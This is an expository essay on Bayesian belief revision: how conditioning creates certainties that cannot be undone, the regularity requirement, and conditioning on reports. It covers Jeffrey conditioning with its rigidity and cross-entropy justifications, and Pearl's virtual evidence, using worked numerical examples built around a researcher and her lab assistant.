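Conditioning multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how much better it predicts the evidence than its rival does, so zero odds stay zero however strong the later evidence is. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, discusses an example of Timothy Williamson's. Someone puts a red ball and a black ball into an empty bag, then draws a ball and replaces it 10,000 times. Every draw is red. If she initially gave a probability of one in a trillion to the black ball not having gone in, about forty red draws would bring her to even odds. But if she was certain that it went in, she is still certain after all 10,000 draws.

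Williamson concludes that Bayesian theory needs a different rule. Rescorla thinks the standard result is correct, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Someone who is certain that she put the black ball in should conclude that something unlikely has happened, or that the ball has since escaped through a hole. Perhaps she should never have been certain, but that is a fault in her starting point, not in the rule. This defence is reasonable when the evidence is merely improbable, but it does not help the researcher, whose second message may flatly contradict the first. Rescorla agrees that a scientist must be able to recover when an assistant has misreported a measurement.

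### Where the zeros come from

The researcher's zeros came from evidence she treated as certain, but a prior can also contain zeros from the start. If she initially gives probability 0 to the gauge being broken, no run of strange readings will make her suspect it. Earman notes that this also limits a standard defence of Bayesian methods in science, which relies on theorems that people with different priors will converge on the truth as they gather evidence. Someone who starts by giving the true hypothesis probability 0 will not converge on it by conditioning.

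When a quantity is continuous, some of its possible values must have probability 0 even if nobody has ruled them out. Suppose the instrument's needle can stop at any point on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researcher considers regions of equal length equally likely. Each exact point then has probability 0. An uneven distribution can give some points positive probability, but only countably many. At most n mutually exclusive alternatives can each have probability 1/n or more, and every positive number is at least 1/n for some n. One can therefore list all the alternatives with positive probability by going through these finite groups in turn. The points on the scale are too numerous to list, so the rest must have probability 0.

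Before looking, the researcher is certain, for each point, that the needle is not exactly there, although it has to stop somewhere. Rescorla takes this as a reason not to read probability 1 as unshakeable conviction, since a probability of 0 here means only that the outcome is vanishingly unlikely. The ratio formula does not distinguish vanishingly unlikely outcomes from impossible ones, and it fails for both. The problem is less pressing in the laboratory, because a reading to three decimal places picks out an interval, which has positive probability. But scientific models often condition on exact values. Statisticians have mathematics for this purpose, and Rescorla extends it in his remedy for lost certainties, which a later section explains. Myrvold (2014), however, concludes in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* that probabilities conditional on zero-probability propositions are mostly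 more trouble than they are worth.

### Giving every possibility a positive probability

Regularity is the requirement that only impossible propositions get probability 0. Jeffrey, John Kemeny, Abner Shimony, David Lewis and Brian Skyrms all supported it. One argument for it is again about betting. Suppose not-*r* is possible, but a person gives it probability 0. She will consider a dollar a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if *r* is true. She cannot gain from this bet, and she loses her dollar in the possible worlds where *r* is false.

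Earman finds this argument much weaker than the usual betting arguments, in which the bettor loses whatever happens. Here she loses only in a case to which she assigns probability 0, so by her own beliefs she has nothing to worry about. He also gives a counterexample from quantum mechanics, where a fully specified state can give some measurement outcomes probability 0. If these probabilities are objective chances, and a person who knows the chances should adopt them as her degrees of belief, then she should sometimes violate regularity.

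A more basic objection to regularity is that it is sometimes impossible to satisfy. The proof about the needle also applies to any set of mutually exclusive alternatives too numerous to list, so no ordinary probability function can be regular over them. Defenders of regularity reply that probabilities could include infinitesimals, which are greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. Alexander Pruss showed that for every extended number system, some space of possibilities is too large. Thomas Hofweber answered that one can choose the number system after seeing the space, and that a suitable one always exists. This seems enough to rescue regularity as a condition on priors, though Earman points out that nobody has worked out a version for quantum probabilities.

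Regularity does not last, even where it is easy to satisfy. The researcher's prior was regular, since it gave all four worlds a positive probability, but conditioning on *r* gave two of them probability zero. Infinitesimals do not change this, because conditioning on *r* removes all the probability of not-*r*, however small. Earman argues that if the prior was rational and conditioning is a rational way to learn, the result should be rational too, so regularity cannot be a requirement on rational belief at all times.

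Regularity could still be a requirement on the prior alone. That would usefully rule out prejudice at the start, but would not help with mistaken evidence. The researcher might try to make her probabilities regular again after each update, for example by assigning the not-*r* worlds a total probability of 0.001. But she would have no basis in her current probabilities for dividing it among them, and Earman complains that advocates of regularity do not say how to choose.

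### Conditioning on the report

The researcher arguably should not have conditioned on *r*, because what she learned was that the assistant reported *r*. Bjorndahl (2025) works through a similar case in *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation*. A friend looks at a fair coin and says "Heads". You think there is a 60 per cent chance that he is reporting accurately, a 20 per cent chance that he would say "Heads" whatever he saw, and a 20 per cent chance that he would say "Tails" whatever he saw. The prior probability that the coin landed heads and he reports it accurately is 0.3. The prior probability that he says "Heads" automatically is 0.1 with the coin showing heads and 0.1 with it showing tails. Conditioning on his saying "Heads" therefore gives heads a probability of (0.3 + 0.1)/0.5 = 4/5 and tails 1/5. If you had been certain that he was accurate, tails would have ended up with probability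 0.

The same method works for the instrument. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the assistant looks at the right gauge and reports it correctly. Otherwise she looks at a wrong one, which shows a high reading half the time whatever the right one shows. Which gauge she looks at is independent of the reading and the hypothesis. She then reports a high reading with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 if the reading was high, and with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if it was not. To condition on the report, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of the *r*-worlds by 0.9 and those of the not-*r* worlds by 0.1, then divides each result by their total, 0.5.

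| | Prior | After the report of *r* | Then learning not-*r* | Or learning that it was the wrong gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r and h | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.4 |
| r and not-h | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.1 |
| not-r and h | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| not-r and not-h | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Probability of h** | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The last two columns give the two figures for *h* that a satisfactory method should produce. If the assistant looked at the wrong gauge, the researcher returns to her prior, because a report based on that gauge is equally likely in all four worlds. After AGM contraction, by contrast, she still fully believed "r if and only if h".

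The column for not-*r* contains new zeros because it treats the correction as certain. The researcher would do better to condition on the second message as a report too. Suppose that it comes from a colleague who checks the right gauge and is correct 99 per cent of the time, independently of the assistant's error. The probability that the reading was high then falls from 0.9 to about 0.08, and the probability of the hypothesis falls to 0.25. The latter stays above 0.2 because the assistant's report is still some evidence that the reading was high. Psychologists have found that people go on relying on misinformation after a retraction, and usually treat this as a bias. *The rational continued influence of misinformation* models the original claim and the retraction as conflicting testimony, and argues that some of the lingering influence can be rational. How much of it is rational depends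 on how reliable the two sources are and how the retraction depends on the original claim, as it would if the assistant corrected herself.

Conditioning on the report is also reversible, unlike conditioning on *r*. Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, observes that one cannot work out the prior from the evidence and the conditioned probabilities, which is why the researcher and the colleague with a different prior became indistinguishable after learning *r*. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) derives a rule for removing a piece of data from a Bayesian's beliefs by dividing by the factor that the data contributed. Dividing 0.72 and 0.18 by 0.9, and 0.02 and 0.08 by 0.1, gives 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, which rescale to the original prior. After conditioning on *r*, which multiplies some probabilities by 0, the same rule would require dividing 0 by 0.

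Another reason to condition on reports applies even when everyone tells the truth. Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* discusses three prisoners, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names *b*. If *a* conditions on "*b* will be executed", his own chance of execution falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and it would have fallen equally if the jailer had named *c*. That can't be right, since he already knew that the jailer could name one of them. If *a* instead conditions on the jailer's saying "*b*", and assumes that the jailer picks at random when both *b* and *c* are to die, his chance of execution stays at 2/3, because the jailer names *b* with probability 1/2 if *a* is spared and with probability 1 if *c* is spared.

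Grünwald and Halpern show that, when reports are always true, conditioning on the content of a report gives the right answer if and only if the report was equally likely in every world where its content is true. They also show that this condition rarely holds. So the researcher has reason to include the assistant's behaviour in her model even if she does not fear a correction.

### What this costs

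The researcher wanted to accept *r* and reason from it. After conditioning on the report, she gives *r* a probability of 0.9, which is not a full belief. She can take everything back because she never accepted the reading, and she has to account for the remaining doubt in every conclusion she draws from it. Hansson considers this a serious loss. Full beliefs let people reason by deduction, which is much easier than calculating with probabilities, and the accepted body of scientific knowledge consists largely of claims that nobody currently doubts but that could turn out to be false.

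She is also now certain that the assistant reported *r*. If she misheard, she again has a false proposition at probability 1. In a similar example from Rescorla, John takes a test for a disease that he has a 2.5 per cent chance of having. He reads the result as positive, and his probability rises to about 33 per cent. Later he rereads the letter and sees that the result was negative, which should lower his probability to about 0.13 per cent. Conditioning on "the letter says positive" instead of "the result was positive" would not have helped, because the letter was accurate and John misread it. He would have needed something like "the letter looked to me as if it said positive". A reasoner can always move to a more cautious proposition in this way, but that proposition then becomes certain, so the method is safe only if the reasoner will never need to withdraw it.

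Finally, the researcher must have all the relevant possibilities in her model beforehand. There are sixteen worlds that specify the reading, the hypothesis, the gauge and the report. Each further yes-or-no message doubles that number, so ten more messages would require 16,384 worlds, each with a prior probability. If she hasn't allowed for an assistant who lies, she cannot condition on discovering that this one does. Grünwald and Halpern concede that it is often unclear what the larger space should contain or what probabilities to assign in it, and that the need for it may become clear only after the message arrives.

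Dietrich, List and Bradley (2012), in *A Joint Characterization of Belief Revision Rules*, illustrate this objection with an Olympic sprinter. Before the race he has an overwhelming feeling of strength, and his probability of winning gold rises from 25 to 75 per cent. To represent this as conditioning, we must assume that he already had a probability for having that feeling, and another for having it and losing. But he may never have felt anything like it, and so could not have considered it as a possibility. With Jeffrey's rule, he can start from the new figure of 75 per cent without a proposition describing the feeling.

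## Updating on uncertain evidence by Jeffrey conditioning

The sprinter became more confident without learning any sentence he could have stated. Jeffrey thinks most learning is like this. Those who would always update by conditioning must say what the "new evidence" is, and he objects that the conjunction of everything that has just become certain often omits whatever justified the change. He takes an example from *Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982). You are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you give each a probability of about 0.5. Once you hear the voice, your probability for Gielgud rises to about 0.9. Definite features of the sound made you think so, but you could not list them or recognise the list if someone else wrote it out. Diaconis and Zabell call the demand for such a list "a logician's parody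 of a complex psychological process".

Dietrich, List and Bradley (2014) tell a similar true story in *A Unified Characterization of Belief-Revision Rules*. The economist Kotaro Suzumura had applied for a lectureship at the London School of Economics, and Terence Gorman telephoned him with the result. Gorman had a thick accent, the line distorted it, and Suzumura was not a native English speaker. He got the impression that Gorman was offering him the job, but he was so unsure that he rang Amartya Sen to check. As with the sprinter, conditioning would require him to have had prior probabilities for what he experienced, here the sounds of an accent he had probably never heard. Jeffrey's rule requires only a new probability for each of the two possibilities he cared about, that he had the job or that he did not.

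### The rule

The reasoner starts with a partition E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ, in which each cell has a positive probability. Experience gives the cells new probabilities q₁, q₂, …, qₙ, which add up to 1. (The next section discusses where these weights come from.) The new probability of any proposition H is then:

P_new(H) = P(H | E₁) × q₁ + P(H | E₂) × q₂ + … + P(H | Eₙ) × qₙ

The reasoner multiplies the probability of every world in a cell by the cell's new probability divided by its old one. People were making this calculation long before Jeffrey. Diaconis and Zabell quote a problem from a 1901 textbook by W. A. Whitworth about a race between three runners. News in favour of one runner raises his chance of winning from 2/11 to 1/2, so his chance of losing falls from 9/11 to 1/2. Whitworth multiplies each rival's chance of winning by 11/18, which keeps the ratio between them the same.

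Bayesian conditioning is the case where one cell gets a new probability of 1. If the researcher gives *r* a new probability of 1 and not-*r* a new probability of 0, the formula becomes P(H | r) × 1 + P(H | not-r) × 0, which is P(H | r).

### Rigidity

Every probability function satisfies a weighted average of this kind, but Jeffrey's formula combines the new weights with the old conditional probabilities. This is correct if the conditional probabilities have not changed:

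P_new(H | Eᵢ) = P(H | Eᵢ), for every proposition H and every cell Eᵢ with positive new weight

Jeffrey calls this condition rigidity. If it holds, his rule follows from the axioms of probability, and if it fails, the rule gives the wrong probability for some proposition. He therefore thinks that the rule needs no further justification and that a reasoner only has to judge in each case whether the condition holds.

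In the Shakespeare example, he considers the hypothesis that the reader, whoever he is, loved the actress Vivien Leigh. Suppose you give this a probability of 0.9 if the reader is Olivier and 0.1 if he is Gielgud, and hearing the voice doesn't change either figure. The hypothesis then has a probability of 0.5 before you hear the recording and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 afterwards. But if you also wonder whether the reader had a cold, rigidity fails, because the voice is evidence about that even given that he is Gielgud. You then need a finer partition that combines who was reading with whether he had a cold.

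A good choice of partition can save a lot of work. Diaconis and Zabell imagine a doctor considering three forthcoming operations of a new type, with eight possible sequences of success and failure. A colleague reports that another hospital has done the operation 100 times and succeeded 80 times. The report is clearly relevant, but it is not a proposition about the three operations, so the doctor cannot condition on it in her original model. It also contains no information about the order of successes and failures. If she already considered sequences with the same number of successes equally likely, she can continue to do so. She therefore divides the sequences into four cells by number of successes, chooses a new probability for each cell, and uses Jeffrey's rule to calculate the other probabilities.

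With a finite number of worlds, some partition always satisfies rigidity. If each world with positive probability is its own cell, every proposition is true or false throughout each cell, so its conditional probability stays at 1 or 0. But the reasoner then has to choose a new probability for every world, which Jeffrey describes as starting again from scratch. Diaconis and Zabell show how to find the coarsest partition that satisfies rigidity for old and new probability functions with the same support. It groups worlds whose probabilities changed by the same factor. This helps reconstruct someone else's change of mind, but a person still deciding what to believe does not yet have the new function.

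*Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* treats rigidity as a condition of both ordinary and Jeffrey conditioning, and notes that Jeffrey denied that it always holds. If the assistant's tone of voice suggests to the researcher that the instrument does not measure what she thought, her probability for *h* given *r* may change. If it does, she should not set her new probability for *h* to the old P(h | r), even if she has become certain of *r*.

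### The smallest change that fits the evidence

Another argument for the rule is that it changes the reasoner's opinions as little as the new weights allow. This requires a measure of how far apart two probability functions are. Voorbraak uses cross-entropy, which other writers call relative entropy or Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a new function Q and an old function P, it is the sum over all worlds w:

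I(Q, P) = Σ Q(w) × log(Q(w) / P(w))

Worlds with Q(w) = 0 add nothing to the sum. The sum is 0 if Q and P are the same and positive otherwise. Minimum cross-entropy updating picks the function with the smallest sum among those that satisfy a given constraint.

When the constraint consists of new weights for the cells of a partition, the result is always Jeffrey's rule. To see why, write Q(w) as the weight of w's cell times the probability of w given that cell, and do the same for P(w). The logarithm then splits the sum into two parts:

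I(Q, P) = Σ qᵢ × log(qᵢ / P(Eᵢ)) + Σ qᵢ × I(Q given Eᵢ, P given Eᵢ)

The first part depends only on the old and new weights of the cells, so it is the same for every candidate. The second part measures the changes inside the cells. It cannot be negative, and it is 0 only if every cell with positive weight keeps its old conditional probabilities.

Suppose the researcher raises *r* from 0.5 to 0.95. Under Jeffrey's rule, the cross-entropy is about 0.49, using natural logarithms. If she also divided the 0.95 equally between "*r* and *h*" and "*r* and not-*h*", it would be about 0.71. The increase comes from giving up her opinion that *h* is four times as likely as not-*h* when the reading is high.

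The result does not depend much on the choice of measure. Diaconis and Zabell show that Jeffrey's rule also minimises the Hellinger distance and the variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two functions' probabilities for any one proposition, though other functions can do equally well on variation distance. But the measures give different results under more complicated constraints. Take two yes-or-no questions, with a probability of 0.25 for each of the four combinations of answers, and suppose new evidence lowers the probability of "yes" to 1/3 on each question. Minimising cross-entropy gives "yes to both" a probability of 1/9, while minimising variation distance gives it 1/12. Diaconis and Zabell therefore advise caution about claims that minimising cross-entropy is the only correct way to revise probabilities.

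Jeffrey welcomed these theorems but denied that they justify his rule. He argued that the rule is already known to be right when rigidity holds, so the theorems show that the measures of closeness are reasonable. He thought the theorems were interesting mainly because they suggest what to do when no useful partition satisfies rigidity. He seems right. If someone heard a hoarse voice on the recording and minimised cross-entropy with only the new weights for Olivier and Gielgud as a constraint, she would keep her old probability that Gielgud had a cold. The minimisation gives a good answer only if the constraint includes everything she has learned.

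Dietrich and colleagues derive the rule from two axioms, without using distances. Responsiveness requires the new probabilities to fit what the reasoner has learned. Conservativeness requires her to keep any conditional probability that the new information does not constrain. New probabilities for *r* and not-*r* do not constrain the probability of *h* given either of them, so those conditional probabilities stay the same. Conservativeness is a more general form of rigidity, with the advantage that, together with responsiveness, it also yields Bayesian conditioning and two further rules for other kinds of information.

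### Withdrawing the report

The researcher can now respond to the assistant's first message by raising the probability of *r* to 0.95. She divides the 0.95 between the two *r*-worlds in the ratio 4 to 1, as before, and the remaining 0.05 between the not-*r* worlds in the ratio 1 to 4. The last two columns of the table show how she could respond to the second message.

| | Prior | *r* raised to 0.95 | Then *r* lowered to 0.05 | Or *r* returned to 0.5 |
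|---|---|---|---|---|
| r and h | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| r and not-h | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| not-r and h | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| not-r and not-h | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.4 |
| **Probability of h** | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.5 |

If the assistant says that the reading was not high, the researcher lowers *r* to 0.05, and the probability of the hypothesis falls to 0.23. This is slightly above 0.2, the prior probability of the hypothesis given that the reading is not high, because the researcher still allows a small chance that it was high. If the assistant says that she looked at the wrong gauge, the researcher sets *r* back to 0.5 and recovers her prior exactly.

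Both retractions work because the first update changed only the weights of the two cells. In every column, the ratio of *h* to not-*h* is 4 to 1 within *r* and 1 to 4 within not-*r*, so P(h | r) is still 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.8 and P(h | not-r) is still 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2. A second update on the same partition therefore gives the same result whatever weight the first one gave to *r*, as long as that weight was not 0 or 1. Even if the researcher had raised the probability of *r* to 0.999999, "not-r and not-h" would still be four times as probable as "not-r and h".

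After ordinary conditioning, both of these worlds have probability 0 and their ratio is lost. Skyrms, in *Three Ways to Give a Probability Assignment a Memory*, describes this as a peculiar sense in which a person who conditions loses information every time she learns something, and notes that she might later decide that conditioning was a mistake and wish to "deconditionalize". With Jeffrey's rule, the researcher keeps the ratio. The colleague who gave the two not-*r* worlds 0.25 each now gets a different answer from hers, as he should. After raising *r* to 0.95 he gives those worlds 0.025 each, and after lowering *r* to 0.05 his probability for *h* is 0.515, compared with her 0.23.

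But to return to her prior, the researcher has to know that *r* used to have a probability of 0.5, which she can't work out from the second column of the table. Someone who started with *r* at 0.3 and the same conditional probabilities would have the same numbers after raising *r* to 0.95, and should go back to 0.3 on hearing about the wrong gauge. Jeffrey's rule preserves the ratios inside the cells but not the cells' old weights, so the reasoner has to remember or reconstruct those weights.

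### Why the rule cannot remove a zero

The retraction also depended on never giving a cell a probability of 0. If a proposition A already has probability 0, then P(A | Eᵢ) is 0 for every cell, by the argument in the previous section. Every term in the formula for P_new(A) is then 0, so P_new(A) is 0 for every partition and every choice of weights. The same argument applies to each later update, so no series of Jeffrey updates can remove a full belief.

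The researcher might try to give the excluded proposition a positive weight directly. Suppose she has conditioned on *r*, so that her probabilities for the four worlds are 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, and now wants to give not-*r* a weight of 0.05. The formula includes the term P(h | not-r) × 0.05, but P(h | not-r) is 0/0, which is undefined. If she leaves out the terms for not-*r*, the result is inconsistent, as Earman points out, because the formula gives not-*r* a probability of 0 after she has decided to give it a positive one. Her four probabilities would be 0.76, 0.19, 0 and 0, which add up to 0.95. Dietrich and colleagues therefore allow a cell with a prior probability of 0 only if its new weight is also 0, so that the weight cancels the undefined conditional probability.

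Minimising cross-entropy does not solve the problem of zero probabilities either. If the researcher's present probability function P gives a world w probability 0 and a new function Q gives it a positive probability, then Q(w) / P(w) has a zero denominator, and the cross-entropy is infinite by the usual convention. Every such Q is therefore infinitely far from P, so the method gives no basis for preferring any of them.

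Jeffrey's rule can also create new zeros, because a cell with a new weight of 0 gives every world in it probability 0. If all the weights are positive, every world that had a positive probability keeps a positive probability, since P_new(w) is P(w | Eᵢ) × qᵢ and both factors are positive. In Earman's terms, a reasoner who starts with a regular function and never gives a cell a weight of 0 or 1 will always have a regular function. But he says the rule does not by itself solve the problem of evidence with probability zero, since it only helps people who never encounter that problem.

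The same restriction appears in statistics. *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2025) studies how to estimate the distribution of a hidden quantity from noisy observations when the statistician knows how the noise works. She starts with a guess. For each possible observation, she works out how likely each hidden value would be, then averages these results using the observed frequencies as weights. The average is a Jeffrey update of her guess. It becomes her new guess, and she repeats the process. Each repetition brings the frequencies her guess predicts closer to the observed ones, as measured by cross-entropy, or at least no further away. In its basic form, the method requires her guess to give every possible observation a positive probability. Every guess will meet this requirement if the first one does and the noise could turn any hidden value into any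 observation.

### How far repeated updates can go

Zero probabilities are the only limit on which probability functions a reasoner can reach by Jeffrey's rule. Voorbraak shows that binary updates, which are Jeffrey updates on a partition of just a sentence and its negation, can take a reasoner from one function to another if the first is positive on every world in the support of the second. This takes at most as many updates as there are worlds in that support.

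His example uses two basic sentences, p and q, and starts from a function that gives all four worlds the same probability. The target function gives them 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.

| | p and q | p and not-q | not-p and q | not-p and not-q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Give "p or q" weight 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Give "p and q" weight 2/7 | 2/7 | 5/14 | 5/14 | 0 |
| Give p weight 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

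The first update removes the world that the target excludes. The second puts "p and q" and "p and not-q" in the ratio 4 to 5, as in the target. Since p is true in both worlds, the last update keeps that ratio while adjusting their total to 0.9. The same method works for larger supports. The reasoner first removes the unwanted worlds, then fixes the ratio of the first two remaining worlds, then the ratio of those two together to the third, and so on. The last update in the example also changes the probability of "p and q" from 2/7, the value set by the second update, to 0.4. Voorbraak uses this change in an argument, discussed in a later section, about what should count as expansion for probabilities.

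His condition is necessary as well as sufficient, because a world outside the starting support can never get a positive probability. A reasoner can reach exactly those probability functions whose support is the same as her present one or smaller. She can reverse any update that keeps the support the same, but not one that shrinks it. As with ordinary conditioning, she can gain full beliefs but never lose them. Once the researcher has conditioned on *r*, she can still use the partition of *h* and not-*h* to move the probability of the hypothesis from 0.8 to any other value, but *r* keeps its probability of 1.

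Conditioning on a richer set of worlds, as in the previous section, can produce the same changes in probability as Jeffrey's rule. Diaconis and Zabell prove that a person could have got from an old probability function to a new one by conditioning in some larger model if and only if there is a limit on how many times more probable any world has become. With finitely many worlds, this means that no world has gone from zero to a positive probability. For example, raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.95 has the same effect as conditioning on a report that was 95 per cent likely if the reading was high and 5 per cent likely if it was not. The advantage of Jeffrey's rule is that the researcher does not have to invent a prior for the report after hearing it. Diaconis and Zabell warn that doing so can be extremely difficult psychologically, and cite experiments on how people remember the probabilities they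 once gave to things that have since happened.

### Can it replace ordinary conditioning?

Jeffrey's rule with weights short of 1 can avoid the zeros that cause the trouble. Rescorla considers the rule useful in some circumstances but doubts that it could completely replace ordinary conditioning. Scientific applications of Bayesian methods almost always condition on the data as if they were certain, and he thinks that changing this would have large and partly unpredictable effects on methods that now work well. He also wants a theory of how scientists can recover from the inferences they actually make. A theory in which a scientist never becomes certain of a misreported measurement does not describe the case of a scientist who did condition on it.

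Defenders of the rule can reply that adopting it does not require wholesale change. Jeffrey accepts that conditioning is sometimes appropriate, and his rule includes it as a special case. Elsewhere, conditioning can still be a good approximation. If the researcher gives *r* a probability of 0.999, her probability for the hypothesis is 0.7994, close to the 0.8 that conditioning gives, and she can still change her mind about the reading. Statisticians also use the rule already, though not always under that name. Diaconis and Zabell connect it with iterative proportional fitting, a standard way of adjusting a table of figures to match known row and column totals. The statistician rescales the rows, then the columns, making a Jeffrey update each time, and repeats this until both sets of totals are right.

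This reply is convincing for yes-or-no reports like the assistant's. It is less convincing for measurements on a continuous scale, where every exact reading may have a prior probability of 0 and so cannot be a cell in Jeffrey's formula. Diaconis and Zabell give a more general version of the rule that covers these cases, but it relies on the same advanced theory of conditional probability that Rescorla uses to extend ordinary conditioning.

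Earman objects to requiring that all evidence be uncertain. He jokes that a reasoner who wanted to be safe could make all her observations by dim, flickering candlelight. He thinks allowing for uncertain evidence is a merit in a theory, but requiring it looks self-serving without an independent argument that nobody can ever be certain of what she observes. Such an argument might succeed for instrument readings, since assistants do look at the wrong gauge, but it would not help a researcher who has already conditioned on *r*.

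## Choosing the weights, and why order matters

Jeffrey's rule gives the consequences of new weights, but the researcher has to supply the weights. When the assistant reported a high reading, she could have raised the probability of *r* to 0.8 or 0.99 instead of 0.95, and the rule would have worked with any of these numbers. Even a report that includes a percentage may not settle the choice, because people use percentages in two different ways.

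### A final probability or a strength of evidence

Suppose the assistant says, "I'm 95 per cent sure that the reading was high." She may be giving her final opinion, which allows for everything she knows, including how often the gauge reads high. If the researcher adopts that opinion, she sets *r* to 0.95 and applies Jeffrey's rule. But the assistant may only mean that her glimpse of the dial, taken alone, strongly suggested a high reading.

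Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks (diagrams of which variables depend directly on which), proposed a method for evidence of this second kind, known as virtual evidence. It amounts to conditioning on the report, as in the earlier example of the unreliable assistant. The result depends only on the likelihood ratio, meaning the probability of the report if *r* is true divided by its probability if *r* is false, so 0.95 and 0.05 have the same effect as 0.19 and 0.01:

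new odds on r = likelihood ratio × old odds on r

From a starting probability of 0.5, as in the previous section, applying a ratio of 19 to 1 gives the same result as setting a target of 0.95. The results differ if the report comes twice or if the starting probability is not 0.5.

| Situation | Target of 0.95 | Ratio of 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* starts at 0.5, one report | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| *r* starts at 0.5, two reports | 0.95 | 0.997 |
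| *r* starts at 0.1, one report | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Anyone who knows the old probability can convert one kind of input into the other by dividing the target odds by the old odds. Moving *r* from 0.1 to 0.95, for example, takes a ratio of 171 to 1. Neither kind of input can raise a probability of 0.

Jacobs (2019), in *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*, gives an example where Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's method produce very different answers. One person in a hundred has a disease. A test is positive for 90 per cent of people who have it and 5 per cent of people who do not. Someone looks at a result in the dark and is 80 per cent sure that it is positive. A clear positive would raise the probability of disease to about 15 per cent, and a clear negative would lower it to about 0.1 per cent. Jeffrey's rule averages these two figures with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and gives 12 per cent. Pearl's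 method treats the 80 per cent as evidence favouring a positive result by 4 to 1 and gives 3 per cent.

The results differ because positive results are rare. Before anyone looked, a positive result had a probability of about 6 per cent, and a ratio of 4 to 1 raises this only to 20 per cent. Raising it to 80 per cent takes a ratio of about 64 to 1. Someone who uses Jeffrey's rule here should therefore be sure that her 80 per cent already allows for how rare positive results are.

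### Matching the method to the report

Records of a source's past performance can supply either kind of number. If 95 per cent of the assistant's past reports of "high" were correct, the researcher has a target of 0.95, provided that high readings are about as common now as then. If the assistant reports "high" for 95 per cent of high readings and 5 per cent of the others, the researcher has a ratio of 19 to 1, which she can use even where high readings are rare.

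The output of a statistical model raises the same question. *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) describes how to feed a neural network's predictions into a Bayesian network as virtual evidence, so that the Bayesian network keeps its own prior. This is the right choice if a prediction of 0.8 reflects only the text the neural network was given. If it also reflects how common the condition was in the training data, the combined model counts that frequency twice.

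When evidence is repeated, the user has to ask what the repeated results refer to. Jacobs and Stein (2023), in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*, imagine two positive results and one negative result from a test for a disease with a prevalence of 5 per cent. The test detects 90 per cent of cases and comes out negative for 95 per cent of healthy people. Applying Pearl's method to each result in turn gives a 64 per cent probability of disease. Using the frequencies 2/3 and 1/3 as weights in Jeffrey's rule gives 33 per cent. With 2,000 positive and 1,000 negative results, Pearl's method gives almost 100 per cent, while Jeffrey's rule still gives 33 per cent.

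Jacobs and Stein attribute the difference to whether one wants to learn about an individual or a population. If one person took all the tests and their errors were independent, 64 per cent is the correct answer. If the results came from many people, the frequencies describe the population, and two thirds of the tests would come out positive only if about 73 per cent of the population had the disease. A single Jeffrey update does not reach that figure, but repeated updates of the kind studied in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* move the estimate towards it.

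Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct one's opinions after a surprise and Pearl's rule to improve them with evidence of an expected kind, but admits that this advice is vague. He illustrates it with a case from Dietrich and colleagues, in which Ann is deciding whether to hire Bob. Her probabilities for his competence and experience match the researcher's prior, with competence in place of *h* and experience in place of *r*. She opens his letter to see whether he has experience, but first notices his poor English, and her probability that he is competent falls from 1/2 to 1/8. She had never considered how likely a competent applicant would be to write such a letter, so she sets the new weight directly. She then reads that he has experience, conditions on this, and ends with a probability of 4/11 for his competence. Learning only that he has experience would have given 4/5.

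Surprise explains why Ann had no likelihoods ready, but whether 1/8 is a final probability depends on whether she has already taken her other evidence into account. This test seems more useful than Jacobs's, and it also helps with the burglar alarm example in his paper. Someone is 70 per cent sure she heard the alarm, and the probability of a burglary is 69 per cent by Jeffrey's rule and 2 per cent by Pearl's. The answer is 69 per cent if her 70 per cent already allows for how seldom the alarm rings, and 2 per cent if it describes only what the sound was like.

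A wrong choice between a target and a ratio often shows up when a report is repeated. If the assistant merely repeats the report, applying the ratio again counts one glance at the dial twice. If a colleague looks independently and also reports a ratio of 19 to 1, leaving *r* at 0.95 ignores the corroboration. A report of "fifty-fifty" also helps check the choice, because it moves *r* from 0.95 back to 0.5 if treated as a target but changes nothing if treated as a ratio of 1 to 1.

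Even a well-chosen weight can mislead if the source selects what to report. Grünwald and Halpern extend their analysis of the three prisoners to Jeffrey's rule and find few interesting cases where it is safe to apply the rule without modelling how the reports arise. The rule may be realistic in some situations where every possible report concerns the same partition. An assistant could meet that condition by always reporting on this gauge, but not by reporting on whichever gauge looks most striking.

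### Updating on r and h in different orders

Suppose the researcher gets two pieces of uncertain evidence, one leading her to set *r* to 0.95 and the other leading her to set *h* to 0.5. Starting from her original prior, she gets different results depending on which update she makes first.

| | *r* to 0.95, then *h* to 0.5 | *h* to 0.5, then *r* to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| r and h | 0.494 | 0.76 |
| r and not-h | 0.413 | 0.19 |
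| not-r and h | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| not-r and not-h | 0.087 | 0.04 |
| **Probability of r** | 0.907 | 0.95 |
| **Probability of h** | 0.5 | 0.77 |

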